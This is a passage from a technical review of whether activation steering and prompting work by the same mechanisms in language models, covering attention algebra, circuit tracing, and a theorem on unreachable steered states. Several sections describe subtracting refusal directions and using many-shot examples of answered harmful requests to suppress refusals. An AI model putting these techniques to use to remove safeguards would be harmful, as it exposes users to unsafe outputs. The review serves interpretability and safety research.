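In a small example, each hidden state has two entries, and the head uses the first as the key and the second as the value, with $d_{\text{head}} = 1$ and a query of 1. The context contains a first token $(0, 0)$ and a last token $(0, 2)$. Both have weight $e^0 = 1$, so the output is $(0 + 2)/2 = 1$. Adding a prompt token $(0.69, 8)$, which has weight $e^{0.69} \approx 2$, raises the output to $(0 + 2 + 2 \times 8)/4 = 4.5$.

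To get 4.5 without the prompt token, the last token needs a weight of $1 + 2 = 3$ and a value of $(2 + 16)/3 = 6$. Its key must therefore rise by $\log 3 = 1.10$ and its value by 4, so $r = (1.10, 4)$. The steered output is $(0 + 3 \times 6)/4 = 4.5$.

If the query changes but the displacement stays the same, the match is no longer exact:

| Query | Neither | With the prompt token | With the last token steered |
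|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.67 | 5.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.33 | 3 |
| −1 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

At a query of −1, steering produces only about a third of the prompt's effect. The query in this example is a single number, so any change to it matters. In a larger head, the match holds under any change in the query that is perpendicular to both $k_p - k_t$ and $W_K r$. If queries have 128 entries, such changes span at least 126 of the 128 dimensions. But the remaining one or two dimensions determine how much attention the prompt token gets relative to $t$ and how much steering raises the weight of $t$, and the queries of different words in a reply are likely to differ in those dimensions.

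Zhu and Zhu also prove that the error grows at most linearly with the distance $\rho$ that the query moves along these sensitive directions:

$$\|o_{\text{steer}} - o_{\text{prompt}}\| \le \frac{D\,(2\|k_p-k_t\| + \|W_K r\|)}{4\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\,\rho,$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between any two of the original values. This guarantee can be very loose. Moving the query from 1 to 2 in the example gives a bound of about 5, but the actual error is 0.27.

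### What the theorem says about hidden states

In the theorem, steering and prompting match in what a later token receives from the head, but not in the hidden state of the steered token $t$. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so a prompt placed after $t$ leaves the state of $t$ unchanged, while steering shifts it by $r$. A study that compared hidden states only at the steered token would miss this agreement.

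The displacement $r$ is also far from unique. For one head and one query, it must satisfy 128 equations to produce the right value in a head of this size, and one more to produce the right weight. That leaves nearly 4,000 of its 4,096 dimensions free. Two displacements could be almost perpendicular and still match the prompt's effect on the head exactly, so we can infer little about the direction of an ordinary steering vector from the existence of a match.

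When a layer has several heads, the same $r$ has to work for all of them. With 32 heads of 128 outputs each, this would impose 4,096 conditions on the 4,096 entries of $r$. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads where each head has a displacement that works, but no displacement works for both. In another case, the heads' individual errors cancel once $W_O$ combines their outputs. Matching a whole layer is therefore possible in some cases and impossible in others.

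The proof holds fixed the later token's query and all the hidden states in the context before steering, but in a real model, steering at one layer changes the queries and context at later layers. Zhu and Zhu say they don't establish equivalence across the whole model or during free generation.

They also leave out normalisation and how models encode word order. Many models use RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) steers stored values but not keys, because adding vectors to keys is destructive under RoPE. Zhu and Zhu add their vector to the hidden state before the rotation, which avoids part of this problem. But the angle between a steered token and the token attending to it still grows as the reply gets longer. The same displacement can therefore change the attention weight by different amounts at two points in a reply,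 even if the unrotated queries are identical.

### Tests in OLMo 3 7B

The theorem extends to longer prompts and to several steered tokens that all receive the same displacement. The steered tokens must then match the total weight and the weighted average value of the larger group. Each extra token can add another direction in which the query must not move. With 128-dimensional queries, a prompt of 128 tokens could leave no direction in which the query can move. In practice, though, a prompt token that gets almost no attention would make little difference.

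Zhu and Zhu tested these predictions on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B. The number of free dimensions fell as they added prompt tokens or steered tokens. This follows almost directly from the algebra, so we learn little from it about the model except that its keys point in different directions.

The second test is more informative because it used the model's actual attention computation, including normalisation and positional encoding. They used a four-token prompt, steered one input token and three generated ones, and fitted the vector to match the prompted output at one query. The error was very small at that query and grew as they moved the query along the sensitive directions. This supports the geometry, but because they chose the movements artificially, the test doesn't show how far queries move between the words of a real reply. That distance determines whether one vector can imitate a prompt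 throughout the reply.

In the third test, the error tended to grow with prompt length when only the last input token received the vector. It also tended to grow when more tokens were steered to imitate a single prompt token. Constant steering usually applies a vector at every token, so it may imitate a prompt's effect on attention less closely than steering fewer tokens would.

### The displacement for a safety prompt

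The constructed displacement is specific to one prompt and one input, whereas a difference-in-means vector is the same for every input. To compare their directions, Zhu and Zhu took 100 inputs and appended a safety prompt that told the model to respond safely and refuse harmful requests. For each input, they solved for a displacement across all heads that would make the attention output at the first generated token match its value in the prompted run. They computed the cosine between this displacement and a difference-in-means vector for safety at different layers of OLMo 3 7B.

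The main text calls the two directions "highly correlated", but the appendix, which presents the measurements, reports positive cosines at the evaluated layers and describes them as "partial directional alignment". The appendix's description is better, because even a cosine of 0.05 would be positive and above chance but account for only 0.25% of the displacement's squared length.

Another reason for caution is that the displacement partly consists of the difference between the prompt's hidden states and the last input token's, which also reflects the tokens' identities and positions. Zhu and Zhu don't report the cosine for a neutral prompt of the same length, which would show how much of the alignment comes from the safety content.

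Second, it is unclear what the safety vector represents. Zhu and Zhu compute it by subtracting the average for 100 harmful examples from the average for 100 benign ones. Arditi and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order to get their refusal direction, and adding it made models refuse. If Zhu and Zhu's examples are also requests without answers, their vector should point roughly away from refusal, yet they report that it makes the model refuse. Differences in datasets and models are unlikely to explain the reversed sign. Computing the cosine between the safety vector and a refusal direction extracted in the same model would help settle what the positive alignment means.

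### Steering only the first few tokens

Zhu and Zhu also tested whether ordinary steering vectors still work when they are added only at the start of a reply instead of throughout. In the shortest version, they steered only the last prompt token, and in a longer version they also steered the first four generated tokens.

They used four models, Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B, and five tasks. Three tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing with positive sentiment and being polite. In the other two, the model solved a maths problem step by step and then had to give its final answer either in a box or in plain text. They measured side effects by accuracy on general knowledge questions for the first three tasks and on the maths problems for the other two.

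Steering one to five tokens often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and reduced accuracy less. Steering five tokens had a stronger effect than steering one but generally reduced accuracy more. In some settings, continuous steering had a stronger effect than steering only a few tokens.

This may be partly because steering strongly at one token can replace steering weakly at many. If a later token gives a quarter of its attention to one token and three quarters to another, adding a vector to both at strength 1 contributes about as much to the later token as adding it only to the first at strength 4. In OLMo 3 7B, the strength predicted by this rule gave the closest match to the attention output under continuous steering. The rule leaves out steering's direct effect on each generated token's query and prediction, so it can't explain all of continuous steering's behaviour.

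Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers, and that steering counters this tendency better than an instruction to answer in plain text.

This difference could arise even if prompting and steering work by the same mechanism. For the formatting tasks, the vector is the average hidden state at the last prompt token with the instruction minus the average without it. It therefore measures the average shift the instruction causes, and steering can make that shift larger than the instruction does. At a strength setting of 1, the added vector is as long as a typical hidden state, and Zhu and Zhu tried settings up to 10. They also chose among nine layers and several strengths for steering but used one fixed wording for each prompt. The plain-text prompt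 doesn't include an instruction not to use a box, so a more explicit prompt might have closed the gap.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, give stronger evidence that steering through the context isn't equivalent to prompting. They trained vectors to make a model bring a given concept into its answers. Some vectors acted on the whole sequence, and others on only the first two and last two prompt tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. The first two columns give a score from 0 to 2 that combines use of the concept, relevance and fluency.

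| Method | Score, ordinary requests | Score, requests that forbid the concept | Accuracy on arithmetic problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 97.0 |
| Written prompt | 1.06 | 0.13 | 93.4 |
| Vector on the whole sequence | 0.92 | 0.91 | 6.6 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 1.05 | 0.71 | 78.2 |

On ordinary requests, the written prompt and the four-token vector score almost the same. But when the request forbids the concept, the written prompt loses nearly all its effect, while the vector keeps about two thirds of its score. The order of the text doesn't seem to explain this, because Bao and colleagues put the written prompt before the request, and in preliminary tests it did even worse after the request. The prompt apparently acts as one instruction competing with another, while a conflicting instruction can't easily cancel the vector's effect.

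The two kinds of trained vector also point in different directions. For the same concept, Bao and colleagues found cosines below 0.25 between four-token and whole-sequence vectors, with values closest to zero in the largest model. When they changed the training objective instead of the steered tokens, the cosines stayed above 0.5. They conclude that a vector trained for the whole sequence can't simply be applied to a few prompt tokens.

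Zhu and Zhu's results can be consistent with this, even though they use the same vector for brief and continuous steering, because a vector can work at a few tokens without being the best one for them. They also extracted their vectors at the last prompt token, where brief steering begins, and chose a new strength for each duration. Their tasks may also be easier, because a refusal or a polite tone often follows from the first few words, while weaving an unrelated concept into an answer takes more sustained steering.

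### Why a brief intervention can last

Zhu and Zhu offer two explanations for why the effect outlasts the steering. Steering may change an internal state that persists and guides the reply, or it may change the first few words, which then influence the rest. In one of their examples, steering the last prompt token makes the model begin with "Sorry", and a refusal follows. An unsteered model might well continue the same way after that word.

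The opening words don't explain the results on the formatting tasks as easily, because the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. But the reasoning could pass their effect on to the answer if, for example, the model also leaves its intermediate results unboxed.

An internal state could plausibly persist through the key-value cache, where a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens while generating text. Steering the last prompt token changes its stored keys and values in later layers, and every new token can attend to them, just as it can attend to a written instruction. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) applies vectors to the cache to make models reason in a more structured way. Even then, the effect could pass from the cache to the first few words of the reply, and from those words to the rest.

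Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. To tell them apart, an experimenter could let a steered model write the start of a reply, restore the steered token's original keys and values, recompute the states of the words written so far, and let the model continue. If the behaviour persists, the opening words are enough to sustain it. The reverse test would keep the steered keys and values but replace the opening words with those of an unsteered reply.

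### Intervening on attention directly

Zhu and Zhu change a hidden state so that attention produces the right output. In *Prompt-Activation Duality* (2026), Kang, Liu and colleagues intervene more directly, at the level of attention. According to Zhu and Zhu, their interventions follow the contributions that a prompt makes to attention. The method is therefore designed to resemble prompting somewhat, as are trait vectors made from persona prompts. If it works, that would show that a prompt's contribution to attention is worth copying, but not that ordinary steering vectors copy it.

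Another method leaves the written instruction in place and changes how much attention it gets. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) rescales the keys of the instruction's tokens but not their values. In a single head, this changes the attention weight on each instruction token without changing the information the token contributes. Comparing this method with a steering vector added on top of a prompt would also test whether the vector does more than emphasise the instruction.

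## The circuits that steering and prompting use

Zhu and Zhu's theorem describes what one attention head passes to a later token. In a real model, prompts and steering vectors act through many heads and MLPs at once. The two methods could start from different places and still use mostly the same heads and MLPs, so researchers need to trace which components carry each effect.

### What a head attends to and what it copies

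An attention head's QK circuit ($W_Q^\top W_K$) sets the attention weights, and its OV circuit ($W_O W_V$) determines what the head copies. In "The cat slept because it was tired", the QK circuit might make "it" attend to "cat", and the OV circuit would determine what the head copies from "cat" into the state of "it".

Constant steering treats the two circuits very differently. Suppose a researcher adds $\alpha s$ to every token's hidden state. With the attention weights $a_{ij}$ held fixed, and leaving out normalisation, the head's output becomes

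$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, W_O W_V (h_j + \alpha s) = \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_O W_V h_j + \alpha\, W_O W_V s,$$

because the weights sum to 1. The head adds the same transformed copy of the vector whichever tokens it attends to.

The vector also enters the queries and keys, so it can change the weights. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$(W_Q h_i)^\top (W_K h_j) + \alpha\,(W_Q s)^\top (W_K h_j) + \text{terms that are the same for every } j.$$

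Adding the same amount to every attention score leaves the attention weights unchanged, so only the middle term can redirect attention. This is only approximately true in a real model, because normalisation and positional encoding treat tokens differently.

If the researcher steers only token $t$, the extra output is $\alpha\, a_{it}\, W_O W_V s$, which depends on how much attention $t$ receives. Steering a single token therefore resembles adding a prompt token more closely than constant steering does.

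### Tracing a steered refusal

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces the effect of refusal vectors through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Its main vector is a difference-in-means refusal direction, extracted in much the same way as Arditi and colleagues'. In Gemma, adding the vector at every token raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 100%, and subtracting it raised unsafe answers to harmful requests from 0% to 80%.

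For Gemma and Llama, they also trained two vectors at the same layer, one to make the desired answers as likely as possible (next-token prediction) and the other to make them likely relative to undesired answers (preference optimisation).

A circuit here is a set of edges, each running from the output of one component to the input of a later one. Researchers usually find circuits by patching between two different prompts and checking a one-token answer. Cheng and colleagues adapted this to whole replies, with the same text in both runs:

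1. Generate replies with and without steering, and keep the requests where steering turned a refusal into an answer or the reverse.
2. Run the model over a steered reply twice, once with the vector and once without. At each token, note the next token that the steered run prefers, $y$, and the one that the unsteered run prefers, $y^*$. Skip positions where they agree.
3. Measure the preference for the steered token, $m = \mathrm{logit}(y) - \mathrm{logit}(y^*)$.
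4. For each edge from $u$ to $v$, estimate how much $m$ would rise if only that edge carried its steered value:

$$\mathrm{IE}(u,v) \approx (u_{\text{steered}} - u_{\text{unsteered}})^\top\, \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{\text{strength } i\alpha/10}.$$

5. Do the same with the unsteered replies, average the scores, and build a circuit from the highest-scoring edges that connect the steering layer to the output.

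Qwen has 195,865 edges from the steering layer onwards. Patching each one separately would take too long, so step 4 uses gradients at ten steering strengths.

The researchers tested a circuit by steering the model while resetting every edge outside the circuit to its unsteered value. About 10% of the edges in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen were enough to keep 85% of the steering vector's effect on $m$. The edges outside the circuit had almost no effect by themselves.

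### Different vectors, nearly the same circuit

The three kinds of vector used very similar circuits. When Cheng and colleagues compared a smaller circuit for one vector with a larger circuit for another, the larger one contained roughly 90% or more of the smaller one's edges. A circuit found with one vector also preserved most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice the size preserved less than 10%.

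The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. Two vectors can point in quite different directions and still act through the same components, so the low cosines between prompt-induced shifts and steering vectors, such as those for empathy, don't show that the prompts use a different circuit.

However, the three vectors are less independent than their training methods suggest. Cheng and colleagues generated the training data's compliant answers to harmful requests by steering the models with the difference-in-means vector. The two trained vectors therefore partly reflect that vector's effects.

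Random circuits are also an easy baseline to beat. Some edges may carry the effect of almost any vector added at that layer because they strongly influence the output in general. Finding the circuit for an unrelated vector, such as one for politeness, would show how much of the 90% is specific to refusal. Cheng and colleagues studied one behaviour and one steering layer per model.

### Steering with frozen attention

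To measure the role of the QK circuit, they ran the unsteered model on the text so far before each token of the reply, saved its attention weights at every layer, and imposed them on the steered model while it chose that token. In a second test, they froze the attention values instead. In two further tests, they removed only the vector's direct contribution, to the attention values in one test and to the MLP inputs in the other.

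The table gives the loss in percentage points, averaged over the three models. The first column of results is for making models refuse harmless requests, and the second is for making them answer harmful ones.

| Part of the computation without steering | Loss, harmless requests | Loss, harmful requests | Average loss | Range over the six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights (QK) | 6.3 | 11.3 | 8.83 | 3–15 |
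| Attention values (OV) | 66.7 | 61.3 | 64.00 | 47–96 |
| Vector's direct contribution to values | 46.0 | 48.0 | 47.00 | 17–86 |
| Vector's direct contribution to MLPs | 46.3 | 44.0 | 45.17 | 23–76 |

Steering normally changed the rates of refusal or unsafe answers by 79 to 99 points, so a loss of 8.83 points is about a tenth of the effect. The other nine-tenths or so remains without any direct change to the attention weights. This is consistent with the highest-scoring edges for the difference-in-means vector. In each model, at least half of them led to MLPs, 16–32% led to attention values, and fewer than 8% led to queries or keys, which determine the attention weights.

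Through the values, the steering vector $s$ directly adds $\alpha\,W_O W_V s$ to a head's output, up to normalisation. Cheng and colleagues converted this term into the words it makes most likely. For one head in layer 16 of Gemma, these included "prohibition" and "forbidding", even with the vector trained by next-token prediction, whose own top words had nothing to do with refusal. A head can therefore turn a vector that looks meaningless by itself into one with a recognisable meaning.

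The QK circuit plays a small role partly because the vector is added at every token. Each head then passes on a copy of the vector whatever its attention weights are, as the first equation shows. Zhu and Zhu steer only one to five tokens, so the effect of their steering should depend more on those weights. Repeating the freezing test in their setting would help check this.

The test also leaves in place the vector's indirect effect on attention through the generated text. The unsteered run takes as input the words that the steered model has already generated, so once the reply begins with "I cannot", the saved attention weights are computed with "I cannot" in the context. The 8.83 points therefore measure only the vector's internal effect on attention.

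### How much of the vector matters

Cheng and colleagues also measured how much each dimension of a vector contributes to steering. They divided each dimension's effect on $m$ by its size in the vector, then set the dimensions with the lowest ratios to zero. Steering kept most of its effect after they removed about 85% of the dimensions in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama.

These figures are less surprising than they look, because simply removing the smallest 80% of the entries also kept most of the effect. If a vector's entries follow a normal distribution, the largest fifth of them contain about 65% of its squared length, so the reduced vector still has a cosine of about 0.8 with the original. The evidence for a small set of important dimensions is strongest when more than 80% of the entries are removed, because gradient-based selection then keeps more of the effect than selection by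 size.

The difference-in-means vector for Llama has 3,072 dimensions. Subtracting a version that kept only 9 of them still made the model give unsafe answers to 83% of requests in one set of harmful prompts, compared with 87% for the full vector. But adding the reduced version made the model refuse fewer than 5% of harmless requests, compared with 97% for the full vector. Suppressing refusal and causing it therefore seem to depend on partly different dimensions, although the original method uses one vector for both.

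The three kinds of vector shared more of their retained dimensions than chance would predict. A prompt's shift could likewise match a steering vector on the few dimensions that affect refusal but differ on the rest, in which case their cosine similarity would be low. Comparing the shift with the reduced vectors would test this.

### Why freezing attention would stop a prompt

A prompt can affect a fixed reply only through attention. Freezing attention at the unprompted pattern, which gives the prompt's tokens no weight, would therefore remove the prompt's entire effect, whereas freezing attention removes only about a tenth of steering's effect.

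This contrast proves that the two methods enter the model by different routes, but it doesn't show that a prompt works mainly by *changing* attention, because removing a prompt also removes the tokens that carry its information. In the steering comparison, the frozen and unfrozen runs contain the same tokens.

A fairer test would run the model with neutral text of the same length in place of the instruction, save the attention weights, and use them in the run with the real instruction. The instruction's tokens would then receive the same attention as the neutral ones, but their value vectors would still carry the instruction. If most of the effect survived, the prompt's effect would also depend mainly on the OV circuit.

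In their patching experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared only steered and unsteered runs. They used a refusal instruction only to generate training answers for the two learned vectors. Their results therefore don't rule out that later layers process a prompt's information through the same MLPs and attention values that carry a steering vector's effect. A partial overlap wouldn't be unusual, since Davidson and colleagues found that even demonstrations and instructions for the same task share only some of their most important heads.

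### How a steering shift changes between layers

A comparison of later layers also has to allow for changes in the steering shift itself. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to improve mathematical reasoning, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. In Qwen, the best single-layer vector raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3% to 40.1%, close to the 43.8% from full fine-tuning.

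Vectors at many layers worked about equally well. One possible reason is that an early vector turns into the later ones as it passes through the network. To test this, Sinii and colleagues steered at layer $i$ and measured the shift $\Delta_{\ell,i}(x)$ at each later layer $\ell$, with the text $x$ held fixed. They used two cosines, averaged over the dataset:

$$\cos\bigl(\Delta_{\ell,i}(x),\; \mathbb{E}_x[\Delta_{\ell,i}(x)]\bigr) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos\bigl(\Delta_{\ell,i}(x),\; s_\ell\bigr).$$

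The first measures how closely individual shifts agree with their average. The second compares the shift with $s_\ell$, the vector trained for that later layer. The table shows both for a vector added at layer 0 of Qwen, whose layers are numbered 0 to 27.

| Layer where the shift is measured | Cosine with the average shift | Cosine with that layer's own vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
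| 14 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 27 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

The same steering vector is added at every token, but the model's computations soon make its effect depend on the context. The resulting shifts still share a common component, though it can be weak. The lowest cosine with the average shift was 0.29 in Qwen and 0.24 in Llama, for vectors added at other layers. Steering therefore gains some of the token-to-token variation that a prompt has from the start, which may contribute to the drop in relative error that Heyman and Vandeputte saw in later layers.

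The second cosine shows that the early vector does not turn into the later ones. Sinii and colleagues conclude that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms. As further evidence, they trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither worked as well as the originals. However, the three refusal vectors show that vectors with low cosines can share a circuit, so a low cosine between an early vector's shift and a later vector does not establish how much of the later computation they share.

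The average shifts at the final layer are more alike. Comparing them for every pair of steering layers in Qwen, Sinii and colleagues found three groups:

- Layers 0 to 17 produced similar final shifts.
- Layers 18 to 26 formed a second group, but the cosine between any two layers from 0 to 26 was still at least 0.75.
- Layer 27, the last, had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others.

So steering vectors added at very different layers can shift the output in much the same direction on average. A prompt and a steering vector could converge in the same way. But agreement this close to the output might only mean that the interventions favour the same words, so it is weak evidence of how the model arrived at them.

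The last-layer vector works in a different and very simple way. No later layer can process it, so it directly changes the probabilities of the next token, mostly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues instead put "To" at the end of the prompt, the unsteered model gained 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's benefit, so much of the steering effect in this case comes from a word that could be written in the prompt.

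Steering one layer earlier also relied little on changes to attention weights. In Qwen, adding the vector after the final attention step kept over half of its benefit. Adding it to the value input of one particular head recovered the rest, while adding it to any single query or key made little difference. In Llama, adding the vector after attention kept about 70% of the benefit, but no single head accounted for the rest.

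### Evidence from remapped answers and late subtraction

Shih and colleagues come closest to comparing prompted and steered computations. They compared function vectors with the states that correct examples produce, and ran two experiments on what the model does with the vector afterwards.

In the first test, the researchers kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the vector's effect didn't reverse, and part of it still favoured the same literal label as before. The models can therefore use written information about the labels that the vector doesn't adapt to. This is evidence that prompting and steering involve different computations, though it concerns function vectors for simple tasks and may not apply to traits or refusal.

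In the second, which covered two models and four word tasks, they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. Subtracting it in early layers removed the task-specific effect, which suggests that the model had not quickly converted the vector into a lasting representation of the task. The effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, where other vectors of the same length also began to affect the answer.

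Control vectors had much less effect than the function vector in Llama, but three of them had slightly more effect in Qwen. On a scale where restoring the correct-prompt states at all later layers scores 1, Llama's function vector scored 0.82, while four other directions of the same length scored between −0.32 and 0.09. Qwen's function vector scored 0.54, while three structured alternatives, including another task's function vector, scored 0.61 to 0.67 and a random direction scored 0.18. The Qwen result is therefore little evidence that the vector triggered the same task-specific computation as the examples.

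### The missing comparison

Interpretable features would allow a more detailed comparison. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to recognisable topics. An attribution graph shows how strongly features influence one another across layers. If a prompt and a steering vector activated the same features, and those features influenced one another in the same way, that would be good evidence that their computations converge.

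*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) presents graphs of this kind for steered runs in which a model has to report whether it detects an injected concept. In one of them, a "bread" vector added at layer 37 activates a feature for food preferences. The effect then passes through several other features to one at layer 60 that is active just before affirmative answers. The same general patterns appeared for all 28 concepts tested. A graph of the same model prompted to think about bread would show whether the prompt acts through any of the same features.

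No published work appears to measure how much the active features overlap between prompted and steered runs, provide a matched pair of attribution graphs, or patch hidden states from one kind of run into the other.

The materials from Cheng and colleagues' study would be enough for a first test. Their refusal instruction tells the model to treat a question as dangerous and refuse. An experimenter could give the model a harmless question in three conditions: with this instruction, with neutral text of the same length, and with the neutral text plus the refusal vector. Having the model process the same refusal text in all three conditions would keep the reply's wording fixed.

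The experimenter would then find one circuit for the instruction and another for the vector, both measured against the neutral run. They could start by counting the edges the circuits share, but swapping the circuits would be more informative. In one swap, the experimenter would keep the edges in the vector's circuit at their values from the instructed run, set all others to their neutral values, and measure how much of the instruction's effect remained. The reverse swap would test whether the instruction's circuit can carry the vector's effect.

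Interpreting the overlap would require an unrelated vector's circuit as a baseline and a breakdown by layer. Shared edges in the middle layers would be much better evidence of a common computation than shared edges near the output.

A prompt also keeps supplying information after the layer where steering begins. The experimenter could block attention to the instruction's tokens from that layer onwards to isolate what the prompt has already contributed. The question's tokens may already contain information from the instruction by then, so the experimenter would also have to reset their states to the values from the neutral run. If the model still refused, the states of the reply's tokens at that layer would be enough to produce the instruction's effect, and the experimenter could compare them directly with the steered states.

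## Whether any prompt can produce a steered state

Most comparisons measure how close a steered state comes to the state under one particular prompt. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) instead ask whether any prompt could make the model produce exactly the same hidden state without steering. They prove that almost surely none can, and they warn against treating the success of steering as evidence of what prompts can do.

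### Why a steered state misses every prompt

A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. At a given layer, each prompt produces one hidden state at its last token. The states that prompts can reach are therefore separate points in a continuous space, and Mishra and colleagues call the gaps between them holes.

Suppose a hidden state were a single number, and prompts could produce only the whole numbers from 0 to 100. A researcher starts at 40 and adds a number drawn at random from the continuous range between 0 and 2. A prompt could produce the result only if the added number is exactly 0, 1 or 2, and the probability of that is zero.

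Steering vectors aren't random, however, so a steered state can coincide with a reachable point. For example, subtracting the mean of 44 and 46 from the mean of 50 and 54 gives a displacement of 7, and adding that to 40 gives 47, which is reachable. To rule out such coincidences, the proof relies on the randomness of the model's initial weights. A small change in the weights moves every reachable point by a slightly different amount, so the sum no longer exactly equals a reachable point.

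The proof extends a result from Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, that two different prompts almost surely give different last-token states. It has five steps:

1. Choose a steered text and a candidate prompt. Let $\Theta$ be the model's weights, $h(\Theta)$ the state of the steered text just before the addition of the vector, $v(\Theta)$ the steering vector and $h'(\Theta)$ the candidate's state. The candidate reproduces the steered state only if
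$$g(\Theta) = \|h'(\Theta) - h(\Theta) - \alpha v(\Theta)\|^2 = 0.$$
2. Show that $g$ is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. This holds because a transformer combines sums, products, exponentials and other smooth functions, and a difference-in-means vector is an average of the resulting states.
3. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. One choice of weights with $g > 0$ therefore rules out the first possibility. Mishra and colleagues construct such weights by hand, for instance by making the state depend only on a token's position.
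4. Random initial weights then give $g = 0$ with probability zero. Training doesn't change this, because a finite number of gradient descent steps can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any.
5. Repeat the argument for every pair of texts. There are only countably many pairs, so the probability that any of them matches is still zero.

A researcher could still choose a vector that makes one steered state equal one prompted state. Mishra and colleagues prove that the same vector almost surely fails to produce a match at the next token, where the difference between the prompted and unsteered states is not the same. This is consistent with the exact match that Zhu and Zhu derived, because their result applies to the output of one attention head, not to the steered token's own state.

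### The assumptions behind the proof

For difference-in-means vectors, the proof assumes that the example prompts vary in length and that no token position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Mishra and colleagues say that both assumptions hold for all practical sets. The second is false for chat models, whose prompts all begin with the same template tokens. The error seems harmless, because the step that uses the assumption fails only if every positive example ends in one token and every negative example ends in a different one. This doesn't happen with a refusal direction, because the prompts used to compute it all end in the same template.

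Finite precision is a more serious limitation. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover quantised models, which store numbers coarsely, but ordinary models also round their numbers. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, so it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 128,000, which is about 17 bits per token, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states. Some of these prompts must therefore share a state, and the theorem can't guarantee that no prompt produces a given steered state. There may still be no such prompt, since prompts might produce only a small fraction of the possible states.

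### Missing a state exactly and missing it by a lot

The theorem sets no minimum distance between steered and prompted states. If the reachable points on the line were 0.001 apart instead of 1, a random displacement would still miss all of them with probability one, but it would never end more than 0.0005 from the nearest point. The theorem also applies to a steering vector scaled down to a billionth of its length, which would leave the model's behaviour practically unchanged.

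Different prompts don't normally produce exactly the same state either. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that even adding a space to a prompt almost surely changes its last-token state, so a paraphrase almost surely won't reproduce the original's state exactly. In a sample of 100,000 prompts, they found that the closest pair of last-token states in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. Each figure is the smallest of about five billion distances, so typical prompts are further apart. To show a practical gap, a steered state would have to be much further from its nearest prompted state than prompted states usually are from their nearest neighbours.

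### Searching for the nearest prompt

Trying every prompt is impossible, so Mishra and colleagues tested selected prompts in three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They steered the models by subtracting a refusal direction or adding a trait vector for evil, and used ten test prompts for each method.

Their first method was SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. It goes through the vocabulary at the first position until a token produces the observed state, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered states, but with steered states it failed at the first token for every prompt in every model. A version of Llama with four-bit weights gave similar results.

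Mishra and colleagues then accepted the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match. This usually recovered the original prompt exactly, and the model answered it as it would without steering. The same happened at higher steering strengths.

So the nearest state that the search found was usually the unsteered one. If steering adds a vector at a single layer, the distance between the steered and unsteered states at that layer is the length of the added vector, $|\alpha|\,\|v\|$. This distance is proportional to the steering strength, so a weak enough vector makes it arbitrarily small. The measured gap therefore depends entirely on steering strength, whereas the theorem holds at any nonzero strength.

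The return to the original prompt is also evidence about the vector's direction. For the original token to remain the nearest, the vector must move the state less than half of the way toward any other token's state. Even a long vector can meet this condition if it is nearly perpendicular to the differences between tokens' states. One would expect this of a vector for refusal or evil, which shouldn't turn one word into another.

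But prompts usually change behaviour by adding text before a question. This search can't do that, because it looks for a prompt of the same length whose states match position by position. It also fixes each token before considering the next. Failure at the first token rules out an exact match of this kind, but the search could still miss the nearest prompt overall. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, it tests at most 2.6 million candidates out of about $10^{102}$.

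### Adding examples before the request

The second method allowed longer prompts. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test request, then compared the hidden states with those of the steered model on the same request and reply. In Llama, 32 or 64 examples often stopped the model from refusing. But the distance to the steered states was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more. In the other models, the distance barely changed or rose slightly.

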